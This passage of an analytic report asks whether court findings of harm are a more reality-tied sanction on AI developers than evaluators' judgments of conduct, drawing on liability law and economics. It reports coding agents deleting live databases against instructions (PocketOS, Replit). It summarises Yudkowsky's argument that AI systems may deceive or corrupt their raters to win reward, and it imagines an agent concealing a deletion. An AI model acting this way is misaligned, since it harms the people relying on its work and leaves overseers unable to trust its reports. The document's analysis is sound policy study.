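# Whether harm found by a court is closer to reality than an evaluator's judgment of conduct

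## How a harm-based sanction is decided, and what is in dispute

A harm-based sanction is a payment or penalty triggered by harm, regardless of how much care the responsible party took. A conduct-based sanction depends on an evaluator's judgment of the behaviour itself. The evaluator may be a safety reviewer, a peer reviewer or a grader of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's outputs. Some writers on AI risk would prefer to base sanctions on harm where possible. They reason that an AI system might learn to look well behaved in front of a reviewer, but that an injury to a person is hard to fake or hide.

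Before a harm-based sanction can apply, a judge, jury, arbitrator or claims office has to find that harm occurred. The harm they find (adjudicated harm) can differ from the harm that actually occurred. The dispute is over whether adjudicated harm is still closer to reality than an evaluator's judgment of conduct.

A related EU directive on defective products came into force in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, was withdrawn before becoming law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left, after a run of incidents involving AI agents. One Green member argued for AI liability rules by saying that nobody calls a phone charger innovative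 when it explodes in the house. The Parliament's centrist parties disagree about reviving such rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in October in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

### From a deleted database to a payment

Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent, a system that can act on a computer, to free up storage. The agent deletes the database of patient records and its backups, and the wards work from paper for thirty hours. On the first night, a woman arrives confused and alone with a severe infection, and a doctor gives her the full dose of an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. Her deleted record listed kidney disease, which calls for a smaller dose. Two days later, her kidneys fail and she needs dialysis.

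The hospital is invented, but a very similar deletion happened in April 2026, when a coding agent wiped the production database and backups of PocketOS, which handles reservations for car rental firms. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, records a 30-hour outage. Agents are a concern for hospitals too, including unauthorised ones, which Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, described as a new security problem for health systems.

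Before anyone pays the woman, somebody has to establish that there was an injury and determine what caused it, who is responsible for it, how large it was and who suffered it.

The law decides which misfortunes count as harm. The final text of the product directive, in the version of the Council of the EU (2024), covers death, personal injury, "medically recognised damage to psychological health", damage to property and the loss of some data. A patient on dialysis is plainly injured, but another patient who spent that night frightened and had no diagnosis from a doctor would have no claim under it.

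Causation is harder to establish, because a severe infection can destroy kidneys even when an antibiotic plays no part. The fact-finder (the judge, jury or assessor who settles disputed facts) has to ask what would have happened to this woman had the records been there. Investigators in Düsseldorf faced a similar question in 2020, when a patient died after a ransomware attack (in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money) sent her ambulance to a more distant hospital. The police wanted to prosecute the attackers for negligent homicide. Schneier (2020), in *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death*, quotes the magazine Wired's account of the investigation, which included an autopsy, consultations with doctors and a minute-by-minute reconstruction. The prosecutor concluded that the patient would have died whichever hospital admitted her, and that the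 delay "was of no relevance to the final outcome".

An inquiry in London reached a different conclusion. In 2024 ransomware disabled the systems of Synnovis, a firm that served hospitals there, and a patient of the King's College Hospital trust died during the disruption. The trust found that a long wait for a blood test result contributed to the death, according to Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025). Neither this conclusion nor the earlier one came from a court, and the two do not contradict each other. They concern different patients, and the earlier inquiry examined whether the attack changed the outcome, while the London one examined whether it contributed to it.

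Under the directive, the claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court may presume some of this. If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with the defect, the court presumes the link. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. If the defendant withholds relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes the defect. The defendant may rebut each of these presumptions. These rules are sensible because the company holds the logs and the patient does not, but they also mean that a court can find that the deletion caused the kidney failure on the basis of a presumption the defendant failed to rebut.

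More than one firm may be liable for the injury. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the firms involved at PocketOS included Cursor, which makes the coding agent, Anthropic, which makes the Claude model inside it, and Railway, the cloud provider that carried out the deletion. The hospital case also involves the hospital, which deployed the agent and whose doctor chose the dose. The directive counts software as a product and treats a firm that puts its own name on a product as the manufacturer. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and where two firms are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from either. A hospital that substantially modifies the agent before using it may also count as a manufacturer.

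The directive treats the AI as a product, and only manufacturers, importers, distributors and similar parties can be held liable, not the AI itself. American tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation in civil courts, also places liability on people and companies. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) discusses the developer as the main defendant and mentions users, cloud providers and others along the supply chain as further candidates. A sanction for the hospital's disaster therefore falls on a developer or deployer, and it changes the AI only if that company retrains, restricts or withdraws it.

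The court converts the injury into a sum of money. Compensatory damages, which are meant to make good the victim's loss, would cover the woman's treatment, her lost earnings and, where national law allows, her pain. Some legal systems add punitive damages to punish or deter. Setting these sums requires forecasting how long she will live, what she would have earned, and whether a transplant will come. Even a loss that has already happened can change in size. The OECD entry on PocketOS lists "significant data loss", while PC Gamer reported a happy ending thanks to the cloud provider. An assessor who priced the loss on the first morning would probably have named a larger figure than one who waited.

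The woman suffered harm, and perhaps so did her family and the patients whose operations the hospital postponed. The agent destroyed the hospital's whole archive, but the directive gives the hospital nothing for that loss, because only natural persons can claim and data used for professional purposes is not covered. The hospital would have to sue under its contract with the supplier or some other national rule. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for businesses that sell agents under their own brand. They are liable for injury to people even without fault, but the directive does not make them liable for money an agent loses.

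Few cases go through all five findings in front of a judge. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that parties settle the great majority of viable tort claims before judgment, and the rest can take years or even decades from filing to final ruling. A settlement payment reflects what each side's lawyers expect a court would find, discounted for cost and delay.

### Strict liability and negligence

Whether the five findings are enough depends on the rule of liability. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care, whereas under negligence it pays only if it did not take such care. If the hospital's supplier had tested the agent thoroughly, limited its permissions and warned customers to keep separate backups, a negligence claim against the supplier might fail, but a strict liability claim could still succeed.

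Strict liability is a purer form of harm-based sanction than negligence, which requires a judgment of conduct as well as harm. To judge conduct, courts look at expert opinion, safety statutes and industry customs, which is roughly what a safety reviewer would look at. Negligence therefore has less to offer anyone who prefers harm-based sanctions because they avoid fallible opinions about behaviour.

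American courts reserve one kind of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developing the most powerful AI systems could conceivably qualify, but they add that courts are reluctant to recognize new activities as abnormally dangerous. They also describe American product liability, which is often called strict, as a mix of standards, some close to negligence.

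The European directive is similar. The patient does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but she does have to prove a defect. A product is defective when it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The manufacturer also avoids liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A kidney specialist cannot measure what a person may expect of a storage-cleaning agent, so someone has to judge it, probably from the agent's logs.

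### The same night, judged as conduct

An evaluator could judge the agent without knowing about the woman, using the instructions it received, the commands it ran, any reasoning it wrote down and the messages it sent afterwards. The evaluator would ask whether the agent's instructions permitted it to delete a live database, whether it checked what the command would affect, whether it stopped to ask a person, and whether it reported the damage accurately.

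In the real cases, these questions had fairly quick answers. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the PocketOS agent ignored instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier incident in which an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. The agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and admitted to unauthorised actions when its user questioned it. An evaluator could mark both agents down the same day, without an autopsy or an estimate of anyone's future earnings.

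The two methods give different results when luck changes the outcome. If the hospital had kept one more copy of its records offline and restored them in ten minutes, the woman would have received the smaller dose, and the harm-based sanction would have shrunk to almost nothing. An evaluator who looks only at conduct would still give the agent the same mark, because it ran the same command for the same reasons. In the reverse case, an administrator wrongly tells the agent that the database is an old test copy, and the agent checks as well as it can before deleting it. A good evaluator might approve of the agent's conduct, but the woman is still on dialysis, and under a pure rule of strict liability somebody still owes her money.

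Both the harm-based method and the evaluator's judgment of conduct rely on facts, and the commands in the log are more certain than the claim that the missing record caused the kidney failure. But the evaluator's judgment has no outside check. The mark rests on an opinion about what the agent did and why, and some of the evidence about why, including confessions like the ones at PocketOS and Replit, is text that the agent itself produced.

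### Why people look to real harm

Interest in harm as a check on AI comes partly from an argument about how AI systems learn. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Point 21 contrasts beliefs with values. When a system holds a wrong belief, Yudkowsky wrote, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". Training then adjusts the system to predict better, and because there is roughly one right answer to what the world is like, many different corrections push its beliefs in the same direction.

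Values do not converge in this way. A system can pursue any of a vast number of goals, many of them stable and consistent, and it gets no corrective feedback from reality when its goal looks right on the cases its trainers test but goes wrong on a wider range. Yudkowsky gives the example of human evolution, in which natural selection shaped our ancestors strictly for leaving descendants. Their intelligence generalised far enough for people to reach the Moon, but their attachment to leaving as many descendants as possible did not generalise as far. Yudkowsky concluded that once a system's capabilities start to generalise, they will generalise further than its alignment, meaning its fit with what its makers wanted.

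For example, if the hospital's agent wrongly believes that a command will clear only temporary files, the state of the disk afterwards will show the mistake, but nothing on the disk will make an indifferent agent care about what happens on the wards.

Critics answer that trainers can penalise a system for bad behaviour as readily as for false predictions, and that the penalty alters the system just as much. Defenders of point 21 reply that such a penalty depends on what the trainers notice and how they score it, and that a system can satisfy the scoring without sharing the aim behind it. Real harm is appealing because, if people's ratings are too weak a signal, perhaps an institution could impose a financial penalty whenever someone actually gets hurt. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal for AI liability gives this idea a legal form, while Yudkowsky's points 18 and 20, on reward signals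 and human raters, suggest grounds for doubting it.

### What would make a finding of harm reality-like

Judging whether a court's finding "hits back" requires a more precise definition of the phrase. In this report, a reality-like signal is feedback that passes three tests. These are working tests made for this report and do not come from an established standard.

1. The facts fix the signal, whatever anyone concludes about them.
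2. The party under judgment cannot steer the signal's errors.
3. Later events expose a mistaken reading.

Rainfall passes all three tests for a weather-forecasting system. The forecaster's arguments cannot change whether it rains. A rain gauge may be faulty, but the forecaster does not influence its errors, and people would soon notice if it recorded no rain during a flood.

The findings in the hospital case do less well on these tests, to different degrees. The woman's kidneys have failed, no lawyer can change that, and a misdiagnosis would soon be discovered. Whether the deletion caused the failure may also have a true answer, but nobody can rerun the night with the records in place, so a wrong finding could go uncorrected permanently. Her damages depend partly on choices about what to compensate and at what rate, and the facts alone may not settle those choices. The same tests apply to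 an evaluator's mark, and both it and the court's findings are imperfect signals.

There are three views on whether a court's finding of harm is closer to reality than an evaluator's judgment of conduct. The first is that harm ties a sanction to fact, because somebody was either hurt or not, and a payment that depends on this is harder to talk one's way out of than a bad review. The second is that a verdict is also a fallible human judgment, open to the same mistakes and persuasion as an evaluator's. The third is that harm is not a plain fact, because its existence and size depend on a baseline and a price that someone has to choose.

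## The view that harm ties a sanction to fact

Supporters of harm-based sanctions hold that a court investigating an injury starts from something that has already happened, and that its mistakes distort behaviour less than those of an evaluator who grades conduct. They can hold this view without believing that courts are accurate. Economists have worked out a precise version of the claim about mistakes, which holds only under certain assumptions.

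### Traces, victims and unknown precautions

In the hospital case, the woman's blood tests, her dialysis sessions and the dose on her chart would exist whatever a judge thought of the agent's developer. Hospital staff made these records to treat her, before anybody thought of a lawsuit. A developer that wants a good mark from a safety reviewer can try to influence how the reviewer sees its testing, its paperwork and its agent's explanations. It has much less ability to influence a finding about whether the woman's kidneys function.

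Harm can also usually be traced to whoever caused it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who worked on climate policy before turning to AI, compared AI with carbon dioxide in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview with the host Daniel Filan. Everyone contributes to climate change, so a person it injures would have to sue the whole world. Weil expects AI to harm specific people through specific systems, which gives those people a specific company to sue. A tax in advance suits carbon better than AI because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whereas two AI systems of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Nobody can yet measure that difference reliably on the day of release, when there is less evidence than after a system has hurt someone.

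Victims have information that a reviewer lacks. The woman knows how she felt before that night and what she can no longer do, and the prospect of compensation gives her a reason to tell a court about it. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, contrasts this private enforcement with public enforcement, in which the state pays police, safety inspectors and tax auditors to find violators. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, concluded that litigants often spend more on proving damages than the proof is worth to society. A victim who sues will therefore usually document the loss thoroughly.

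Weil's main argument is that making companies pay for harm doesn't require anyone to know in advance which precautions are right. A regulator writing safety rules or an evaluator judging conduct needs a view of what a careful developer would do, and Weil told AXRP that not even the leading AI companies know how to build safe systems. A company that must pay for whatever harm it causes has a reason to find out what works and to consider options that a rulebook might leave out. Weil gives the example of waiting six months to release a model, until researchers have better tools for understanding how it works inside.

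Courts that judge conduct tend to ask narrow questions. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, a 2024 essay, gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in a large SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large vehicle. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape a negligence claim if a criminal got around its safeguards and used the model for a huge scam. Weil thinks this would hold even if the company's engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to work.

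Shavell found a similar weakness in how negligence law treats research. Suppose a drug company could have tried to develop a substitute without a dangerous side effect but did not. To find the company negligent, a court would have to estimate how likely the research seemed to succeed at the time and what success would have been worth. The company may expect the court never to learn of the opportunity. It may even avoid looking into the substitute, because the first experiments would be evidence that the opportunity existed. Under strict liability, the company pays for the side effect whether or not the court learns of the opportunity, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant.

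This argument relies on the company, rather than the state, to know what is dangerous, and the company may be wrong. According to *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* (Franzoni, 2021), injurers under strict liability take precautions based on their own beliefs about what causes harm. A developer that sincerely thinks its system is harmless will spend little on making it safe, however large its potential liability. Weil conceded this on AXRP, giving the example of Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who doubts that AI poses an existential risk. Weil proposed requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that they would have to convince a more cautious insurer of their view before releasing anything.

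### Weil's proposal

Weil proposes that courts apply strict liability to training and releasing the most advanced AI systems, as they do to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, with requirements that would increase with a system's dangerous capabilities, and a new use for punitive damages.

The punitive damages address harms too large for anyone to pay for. Weil told AXRP that liability policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, and that after a large enough disaster there might be no functioning court. The proposal therefore makes a company pay for such risks when its system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. In the Noema essay, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, cannot find enough volunteers honestly, and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. The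 court would compensate them for their injuries and add a sum for the catastrophe that a similar but more patient system might have caused.

This only works if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with ten they would probably be too weak. Weil also says that nobody could sue over election interference or the spread of misinformation, and that liability gives companies little reason to fund safety research that benefits everyone.

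Weil has kept to this position. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argued that liability "directly addresses the core policy problem", disagreeing with van der Merwe and colleagues, who gave tort law a supporting role until proper regulation arrives. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation. Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a February talk listed the same three parts: strict liability, insurance that scales with capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

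Other scholars want a narrower rule or a different one. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, supports similar liability for some products that cause physical harm, depending on what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Financial advice does not meet these conditions, because the remaining risk is that markets fall, which an AI adviser cannot control. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) describes the call for strict liability for all AI harms as a "siren song".

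### Filan's question about juries

Filan asked Weil what would happen if juries calculated poorly, either because they were "kind of random" or because they punished whichever party was bigger. Weil answered that juries would not do the job perfectly and did not need to, because what matters is that a company expects to pay for the risk it takes. It is enough that juries are not "systematically biased in one direction or the other" and that their figures roughly follow the risk.

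Weil distinguishes random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low, from systematic error, which goes consistently in one direction. Filan had described both, since a jury that picks numbers erratically makes random errors and one that always punishes the bigger party makes systematic errors. Weil's reply addresses only the random errors.

Weil was also talking mainly about punitive damages, where the jury has to estimate a harm that never happened. In the interview, Weil imagined a company whose system had carried a 0.01% risk of a million deaths and, separately, a one-in-a-million risk of wiping out humanity. At $10 million per death, the figure Filan said American regulators use, the first risk comes to $1 billion and the second, for eight billion people, to $80 billion. A jury that put the chance of extinction at one in ten million would value the second risk at $8 billion,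 and no later event would show which estimate was more accurate.

Weil wants the jury to ask how much risk the developers should have seen when they released the system, which is close to what an evaluator of conduct would ask. The argument from traces and victims supports compensating the people who were hurt, but gives little support to the much larger sum for harm that might have happened.

### Why random error in awards can be harmless

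Weil's reply draws on the economics of accident law. A company deciding whether to pay for a precaution does not yet know what a court will award. It can only compare the precaution's cost with the payments it expects to avoid, which depend on the average award.

Suppose an AI developer faces a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm. A $4 million precaution would halve the chance to 5%. Expected harm would fall from $10 million to $5 million, so the precaution is worth buying. Under strict liability, the developer's decision depends on the awards as follows.

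| Award if the harm occurs | Average award | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving | Worth $4 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly $100 million | $100 million | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | Yes |
| $50 million or $150 million, with equal chance | $100 million | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Always $70 million | $70 million | $7 million | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | No |
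| $20 million or $120 million, with equal chance | $70 million | $7 million | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | No |

The precaution is worthwhile to the developer only if awards average at least $80 million. If the true harm is $100 million and courts award either $50 million or $150 million, every award is off by half, but the developer still buys the precaution. The developer would not buy it if courts always awarded $70 million, even though those awards are closer to the truth. Awards that are too high on average lead to wasteful spending. If they averaged $150 million, the developer would be willing to pay up to $7.5 million for a precaution that prevents only $5 million of harm.

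Shavell gives a similar example in which an accident costs either 100 or 500 and the court cannot tell which. If the court knows that the average is 180 and awards that amount every time, injurers take the right amount of care. Likewise, the court does not have to predict what a particular victim would have earned, as long as its estimates for similar victims are right on average.

Kaplow and Shavell go further, arguing that to the extent injurers choose their precautions without knowing how much harm they might cause, measuring that harm accurately cannot change those precautions. The supplier of the hospital's agent could not have known that a deleted record would belong to a woman with kidney disease. A careful finding about her losses may matter a great deal to her, but it could not have changed what the supplier spent on testing.

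Accuracy does matter for differences in harm that the injurer can foresee or could learn about. Suppose the supplier sells equal numbers of agents to hospitals and to car rental firms, and a deletion causes $10 million of harm at a hospital and $100,000 at a rental firm. If courts awarded the average, $5.05 million, in every case, the supplier would have about half the incentive it needs to protect hospitals and about fifty times the incentive it needs to protect rental bookings. Kaplow and Shavell also found that accurate awards encourage injurers to learn about their risks before they act. Courts can therefore estimate an individual victim's harm loosely, as long as they are accurate about the kind of harm a product tends to cause.

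### When the averaging fails

The example assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, solvent and always sued. A risk-neutral developer treats a 10% chance of paying $100,000 as equal to a certain payment of $10,000. A developer that dislikes uncertainty would prefer the certain payment, so erratic awards might lead it to spend too much on precautions.

Solvency matters more, because it can turn random error into systematic error. Suppose the developer's total assets are $100 million. If courts always award $100 million, it can pay in full, and it buys the precaution. If they award $50 million or $150 million with equal probability, the awards are still right on average, but the developer can pay only $100 million of the higher one. The high awards then no longer offset the low ones, and its average payment falls to $75 million. The precaution now saves the developer $3.75 million, less than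 its $4 million cost, so the developer doesn't buy it.

The developer also has to expect a lawsuit every time it causes harm. If half of all victims never claim, the precaution saves it only $2.5 million in expected damages. Shavell proposes dividing the damages by the probability of a suit, which would double them here, but a court can do this only if it knows roughly how much harm goes unclaimed.

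The developer must also be unable to predict which way the court will err. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, model the court's estimate as the true harm plus an error that averages zero. If injurers do not know the error in advance, strict liability leads them to the ideal result. If they do know it, some go ahead with acts that do more harm than good because the award will be too low. The condition also fails if the developer can pay to lower the awards against it.

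Even so, errors that injurers foresee may be tolerable when the penalty depends on harm. Polinsky and Shavell compared penalties based on harm with penalties based on the injurer's gain. They calculated results for a million hypothetical people whose gains and harms each ranged from $1 to $100, under a negligence rule with errors known in advance. When courts could misjudge both gain and harm by up to $1, social welfare fell by 32% if the penalty equaled the gain and by less than 1% if it equaled the harm. When courts could misjudge harm by up to $25, welfare under the harm-based penalty still fell by only 4%.

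If a penalty is based on the offender's gain and the court estimates a $1,000 gain at $950, the act is still profitable, however much harm it does. Under a penalty based on harm, someone who would gain $1,000 by causing $20,000 of harm will hold back even if the court's estimate of the harm is well off. Basing the penalty on harm therefore leaves more room for error, especially for the worst acts.

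These results all concern mistakes about the size of the harm. Mistakes about who caused it have different effects. In the $100 million example, suppose that courts wrongly reject 30% of the valid claims against the developer and also make it pay an average of $3 million a year for injuries it did not cause. Without the precaution, it expects to pay $7 million for real harm and $3 million for false claims, which is the correct total of $10 million. With the precaution, it expects to pay $3.5 million for real harm and still $3 million for false claims. Because the precaution does not reduce the false claims, it saves the developer only $3.5 million, and the developer drops it.

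*Legal Error* (Schwartz 1998), a survey of research on the subject, describes a related result for people whose only choice is whether to obey a rule or break it. Letting off the guilty and punishing the innocent both make breaking the rule more attractive, so the two mistakes do not cancel out. This is a serious limit for harm-based sanctions. In the hospital case, a court could be wrong about cause, since the hardest finding was whether the deletion or the infection destroyed the woman's kidneys.

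### Random error about conduct

Random error distorts behaviour more under negligence, because liability jumps at the standard of care. A company that falls just short of the standard may have to pay for the whole accident, when slightly more care would have meant paying nothing. If it cannot be sure where a court will set the standard, or how the court will see its behaviour, it has a strong reason to take more care than the standard requires.

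Shavell shows this with an accident that costs 100, which this report treats as $100 million. A company can take no care, moderate care or high care. Moderate care is best for society and is what the law requires. The court misjudges the company's care by one level in either direction 33% of the time, where such a level exists, and by two levels 5% of the time.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Total cost to society | Chance that the court finds the company careless | Company's expected cost under negligence |
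|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 15% | $15 million | 62% | $9.3 million |
| Moderate | $3 million | 10% | $13 million | 33% | $6.3 million |
| High | $5 million | 9% | $14 million | 5% | $5.45 million |

The company chooses high care and spends an extra $2 million to prevent $1 million of expected harm. The court is as likely to overrate moderate care as to underrate it, but only underrating it changes what the company owes, from nothing to as much as $100 million. Under strict liability the company's expected cost would equal the total cost to society, and it would choose moderate care even if the awards were erratic. Shavell's everyday example is a doctor who orders an unnecessary electrocardiogram because it is easier to prove afterwards than a careful examination with a stethoscope.

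Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, give the general version in a working paper that preceded their 1986 article on the same problem. One of their examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to nearby fields. Let x be the level of risk the railway runs, L(x) the expected damage at that level, and F(x) the chance that a court will find x too high. At the socially best level, x*, the railway's incentive to run a little more risk is

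[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which damage and the chance of liability rise with risk. The part before the minus sign is extra damage that the railway expects to escape paying for, because a court may not hold it liable, and this tempts it to be careless. The part after the minus sign comes from the jump. Each small increase in risk raises the chance of having to pay the entire bill, which pushes the railway towards too much caution. The two parts would cancel only by coincidence. Under strict liability F is 1 at every level of risk, so both parts are zero and the railway chooses x*.

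Calfee and Craswell examine a case in which the court is unbiased, with its possible standards spread evenly around the right level. Companies usually still take too much care, although they may take too little when the right level of risk is close to zero. This is the best formal reason to base a sanction on harm rather than conduct, because random error about the size of harm can average out, while random error about conduct generally changes what people do.

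### How much depends on the jump

Two other legal scholars, Kahan and Grady, dispute how large the jump is. Schwartz explains their objection with Kahan's example of a fence around a cricket ground. The best height for the fence is ten feet, but the courts mistakenly require eleven. If the owner of a ten-foot fence has to pay only for balls that an eleven-foot fence would have stopped, falling short of the standard doesn't suddenly make the owner liable for all the other balls that clear the fence. The extra foot costs more than the harm it prevents, so the owner builds ten feet and pays for the few balls that an eleventh foot would have stopped. In Calfee and Craswell's model, this rule also removes the pressure towards too much care, leaving only the incentive to take too little.

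Which account is right depends on whether courts can separate the harm that carelessness caused from the harm that would have happened anyway. Schwartz thinks this is easy for cricket balls but difficult for speeding cars, and that courts often ignore the question when it is difficult. AI accidents are probably more like speeding cars, because it would be hard to say how often a better-tested agent would have deleted the hospital's database. Schwartz also found no evidence in 1998 of how often courts make these errors or how much the errors affect injurers' behaviour, so the models show the direction of the distortion but not its size.

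A court can also judge conduct without any jump. Calfee and Craswell describe a rule under which a company pays the extra expected damage if it falls short of the standard and receives a payment if it does better. The court's uncertainty about the standard then adds or subtracts an amount that does not depend on the company's conduct, so the company chooses the right level of risk. They thought the main drawback was administrative, since everyone would have to come to court, including people who had behaved well and caused no accident.

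That drawback matters less outside the courts. A grader who scores every output of an AI system on a sliding scale already assesses the good outputs as well as the bad. If the scores are right on average and the reward rises smoothly with them, random grading errors can average out much as random errors in damages do. Harm therefore has a formal advantage mainly over pass-or-fail judgments of conduct, such as a finding of negligence or a safety certificate, and less of one over a graded score.

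A sliding scale has a different problem, to which Weil's argument about knowledge applies. To set the payments correctly, the evaluator has to know how much harm to expect from each kind of behaviour, including behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. A court applying strict liability can wait until an injury occurs and measure it. When neither regulators nor developers can estimate an AI system's risks well, this is a larger advantage than the averaging of errors, provided the court can tell which injuries the system caused.

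## The view that a verdict is one more fallible judgment

The economic case for harm-based sanctions still holds when some awards are mistaken, as long as the mistakes average out and the company cannot foresee or influence them. Sceptics doubt that courts meet these conditions. A verdict is a conclusion people reach after listening to witnesses and lawyers, and anyone who can mislead a safety reviewer might also be able to mislead a jury.

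### Yudkowsky's points 18 and 20

When people train an AI system, they score what it does, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Yudkowsky argued in point 18 of his list, published by MIRI, that the score is not a reliable ground truth about whether the behaviour was good, because the system could also get a high score by deceiving the people who give the scores, corrupting them, or replacing them with something else that produces the same signal. Suppose the hospital had trained its storage agent by rewarding it whenever an administrator marked a clean-up as successful. The agent would get the same reward for clearing out junk files as for deleting patient records and writing a report that hid the deletion.

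In point 19, Yudkowsky generalises this, saying he knew of no training method that reliably makes a system care about particular events in the world rather than the rewards and sensory data those events produce.

Point 20 covers honest mistakes. Human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns perfectly what raters reward also learns their errors. If raters scoring answers out of ten all add two points for a confident tone, a confident answer worth 7 scores 9, while a careful answer worth 8 scores 8, and training favours the worse answer. Hiring more raters would cancel out random errors but not this one, because they all make it.

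Neither point mentions courts, so applying them to a jury is an inference. A company under strict liability wants to pay less, and it can do so by causing less harm, changing what the jury believes, or changing who decides. It might deceive the jury by hiding logs, corrupt it by bribing a juror, or replace it by writing contracts that send disputes to a private arbitrator. Bribery is a crime, but arbitration clauses are legal and common. Point 20 applies to juries in a similar way. If juries tend to trust a fluent expert over a hesitant one, a company that studies past verdicts can learn this and hire fluent experts.

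The argument loses some force when applied to courts. Training can adjust an AI system after each of millions of scores, but a developer may see only a few verdicts in a decade, so it has much less to learn from. A rater often works alone, while a jury also hears from a claimant whose lawyers profit from exposing a deception. Yudkowsky's most extreme conclusion, that a system strongly optimising for reward would kill its operators, assumes a system far more powerful than any company's legal department. The argument still supports the narrower claim that a payment depends on what the fact-finder believes, and that a capable defendant may find it cheaper to change that belief than to prevent the harm.

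### Frank and Nesson on what a trial finds

Lawyers had similar doubts long before modern AI. Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge in New York, set them out in *Courts on Trial* (1949). In the conventional account of a court applying legal rules to the facts, Frank argued, "the facts" can only mean what the trial judge or jury believes happened. A witness may have seen, remembered or described an event badly, or may be lying. The jury can also err in observing the witness, and it has sympathies of its own. Frank concluded that when witnesses disagree, nobody can reliably predict who will win, however clear the rules are.

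In the hospital case, a court would need to know whether the doctor would have given the smaller dose if the woman's record had been available. The main evidence would be the doctor's testimony, and the doctor has an obvious reason to say yes. An appeal might not help much, because appeal judges do not see the witnesses and usually defer to the trial court on whom to believe.

Frank accepted that facts exist and proposed reforms, such as special training for trial judges, to help courts find them. The criticism is strongest where a case rests on testimony. The agent's command log and the woman's blood tests depend less on memory.

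Charles Nesson, a Harvard law professor, argued in "The Evidence or the Event?" (1985) that courts want the public to accept a verdict as a statement about what happened, and that this aim explains several odd rules of evidence. People who hear that a company injured someone and has to pay learn not to injure others, but if they hear only that the evidence against the company met a legal standard, they may learn to be careful about evidence instead.

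Nesson's best-known example involves a driver who swerves to avoid a speeding bus at night and hits a tree. The driver cannot identify the bus, but can prove that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses on that road. A civil claimant normally need only show that the claim is more likely true than false, and 80% is well above that. Courts would generally still reject the claim. Nesson argues that the public would see a verdict for the driver as a bet on the odds, and would not accept it as a statement that a Blue Bus vehicle was there.

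Neither verdict gives the bus companies the right incentives. Suppose there are 100 such accidents and Blue Bus causes 80 of them. If courts reject every claim, no company pays for the harm. If they hold Blue Bus liable every time, it also pays for the 20 accidents its rivals caused, and the rivals pay nothing.

American courts found a way around this problem in the litigation over DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to pregnant women and that injured some of their daughters. The daughters often could not tell which manufacturer had made the pills, so courts allowed claims based on market share, with each manufacturer paying in proportion to its sales. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls this the best-known example of courts relaxing the usual rules on proving causation. Under the same rule, Blue Bus would pay 80% of the loss in every case,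 which over 100 accidents equals the harm it did. Its total bill would be right even if no court knew which bus had forced which driver off the road. A similar rule might suit a cyberattack that any of several AI models could have assisted. It would give developers better incentives than a verdict that tried to name the model, but it would not establish what happened in the particular case.

Nesson also thought that the rules making verdicts final and jury deliberations secret help the public keep accepting verdicts. The same rules make a wrong verdict harder to expose, whereas a weather forecaster's mistake is obvious the next day.

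### Ball's complaint about arbitrary verdicts

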